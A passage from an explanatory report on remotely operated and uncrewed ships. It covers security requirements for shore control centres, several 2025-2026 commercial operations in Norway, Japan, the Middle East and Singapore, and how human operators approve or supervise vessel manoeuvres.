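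An intruder could also send an approval. The Code calls for checks that data come from an authorised source, and for a way to cut off a centre whose security has failed. The ship should then enter a fallback state or transfer to another control location, and reconnect only after somebody has verified that the centre is secure. Any approvals from that centre that the ship hasn't yet carried out should lapse.

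### Operations in 2025 and 2026

Norway has an uncrewed ship in commercial service, the 24-metre Reach Remote 1, which surveys and inspects equipment on the seabed. Baird Maritime's *Reach Subsea secures pipeline inspection contract with Equinor* reports that the vessel was fully qualified during 2025 and that the Norwegian Maritime Authority has issued it a certificate to trade in European waters. The Equinor contract covers about 3,500 kilometres of pipeline. Marine Technology News' *Reach Subsea Secures Equinor Contracts for Uncrewed Vessel Operations* (2026) reports that three contracts were due to fill most of the vessel's time from April to September 2026.

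By May 2026, the company had two uncrewed vessels at work, in the North Sea and in Australian waters. Bjørg Mathisen Døving, a vice-president of Reach Remote, told Fenstad (*Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord*, 2026) that the company had to convince the authorities that its control was at least as good as on crewed vessels. Krogness describes Reach Remote 1 as remotely operated, which could mean very different jobs for people ashore: steering her, approving her program's turns or stepping in when something goes wrong.

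Norway's cargo ships have been slower to move to crewless operation. The electric vessel *Marit*, which crosses the Oslofjord, is designed to sail without a crew, but in July 2026 she was still awaiting final approval and carried two people who could take control if necessary, as Krogness reports. In about 2024, one person at a centre in Horten was overseeing *Marit*, her sister *Therese* and the container ship *Yara Birkeland*, and could take over if needed, according to Kongsberg's *first electric autonomous ship*. Yara, the fertiliser company that uses *Yara Birkeland*, reported that she then sailed with a crew of three for regulatory reasons, on a voyage of 11 miles. Overseeing three ships is easier when each also has a crew, so Horten's ratio at that time doesn't show how many crewless ships one person could oversee.

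Kongsberg is also developing screens for a crew that oversees several ships, in a project called SEAMLESS. Normally the crew sees only the most critical information about each ship. When a ship has a problem, the screens change to the full view that operators have for Reach Remote 1, much as Porathe suggested. If several ships have problems at once, another crew takes over. This avoids a queue, but the second crew has to take over when the situation is most difficult. In an encounter like the running example, they would need to be ready within a couple of minutes.

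In Japan, the *Genbu* has an autonomous-navigation notation from ClassNK and a certificate as an autonomous vessel from the transport ministry. The Maritime Executive's *Orca AI Receives ClassNK Qualification for Autonomous Ship Perception* (2026), a company press release, describes her as the flagship of a consortium of 51 companies led by MTI, part of the NYK Group. Three sets of cameras provide all-round coverage and send data on the objects they track to the navigation system. The release doesn't specify who approves her manoeuvres. Her certificate as an autonomous vessel doesn't establish this either, because a ship that can manoeuvre by herself may still need a person's approval to do so.

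Other operators already supervise several small vessels from one centre. Haagensen, an Ocean Infinity executive, writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* (2026) that the company's operators monitor several uncrewed vessels at once in coastal surveillance in the Middle East and intervene when required. This seems closer to supervision with an override than to approval of each turn. OMS Group opened a centre in Singapore in September 2026 for its uncrewed survey vessels, and MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026) reports that it employs certified master mariners to pilot them.

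Most of these accounts come from the companies involved, which makes them a poor source on incidents. To judge the approval step in any of these operations, an outsider would need to know how many proposals each operator receives, how long the operator takes to answer and how often the operator refuses.
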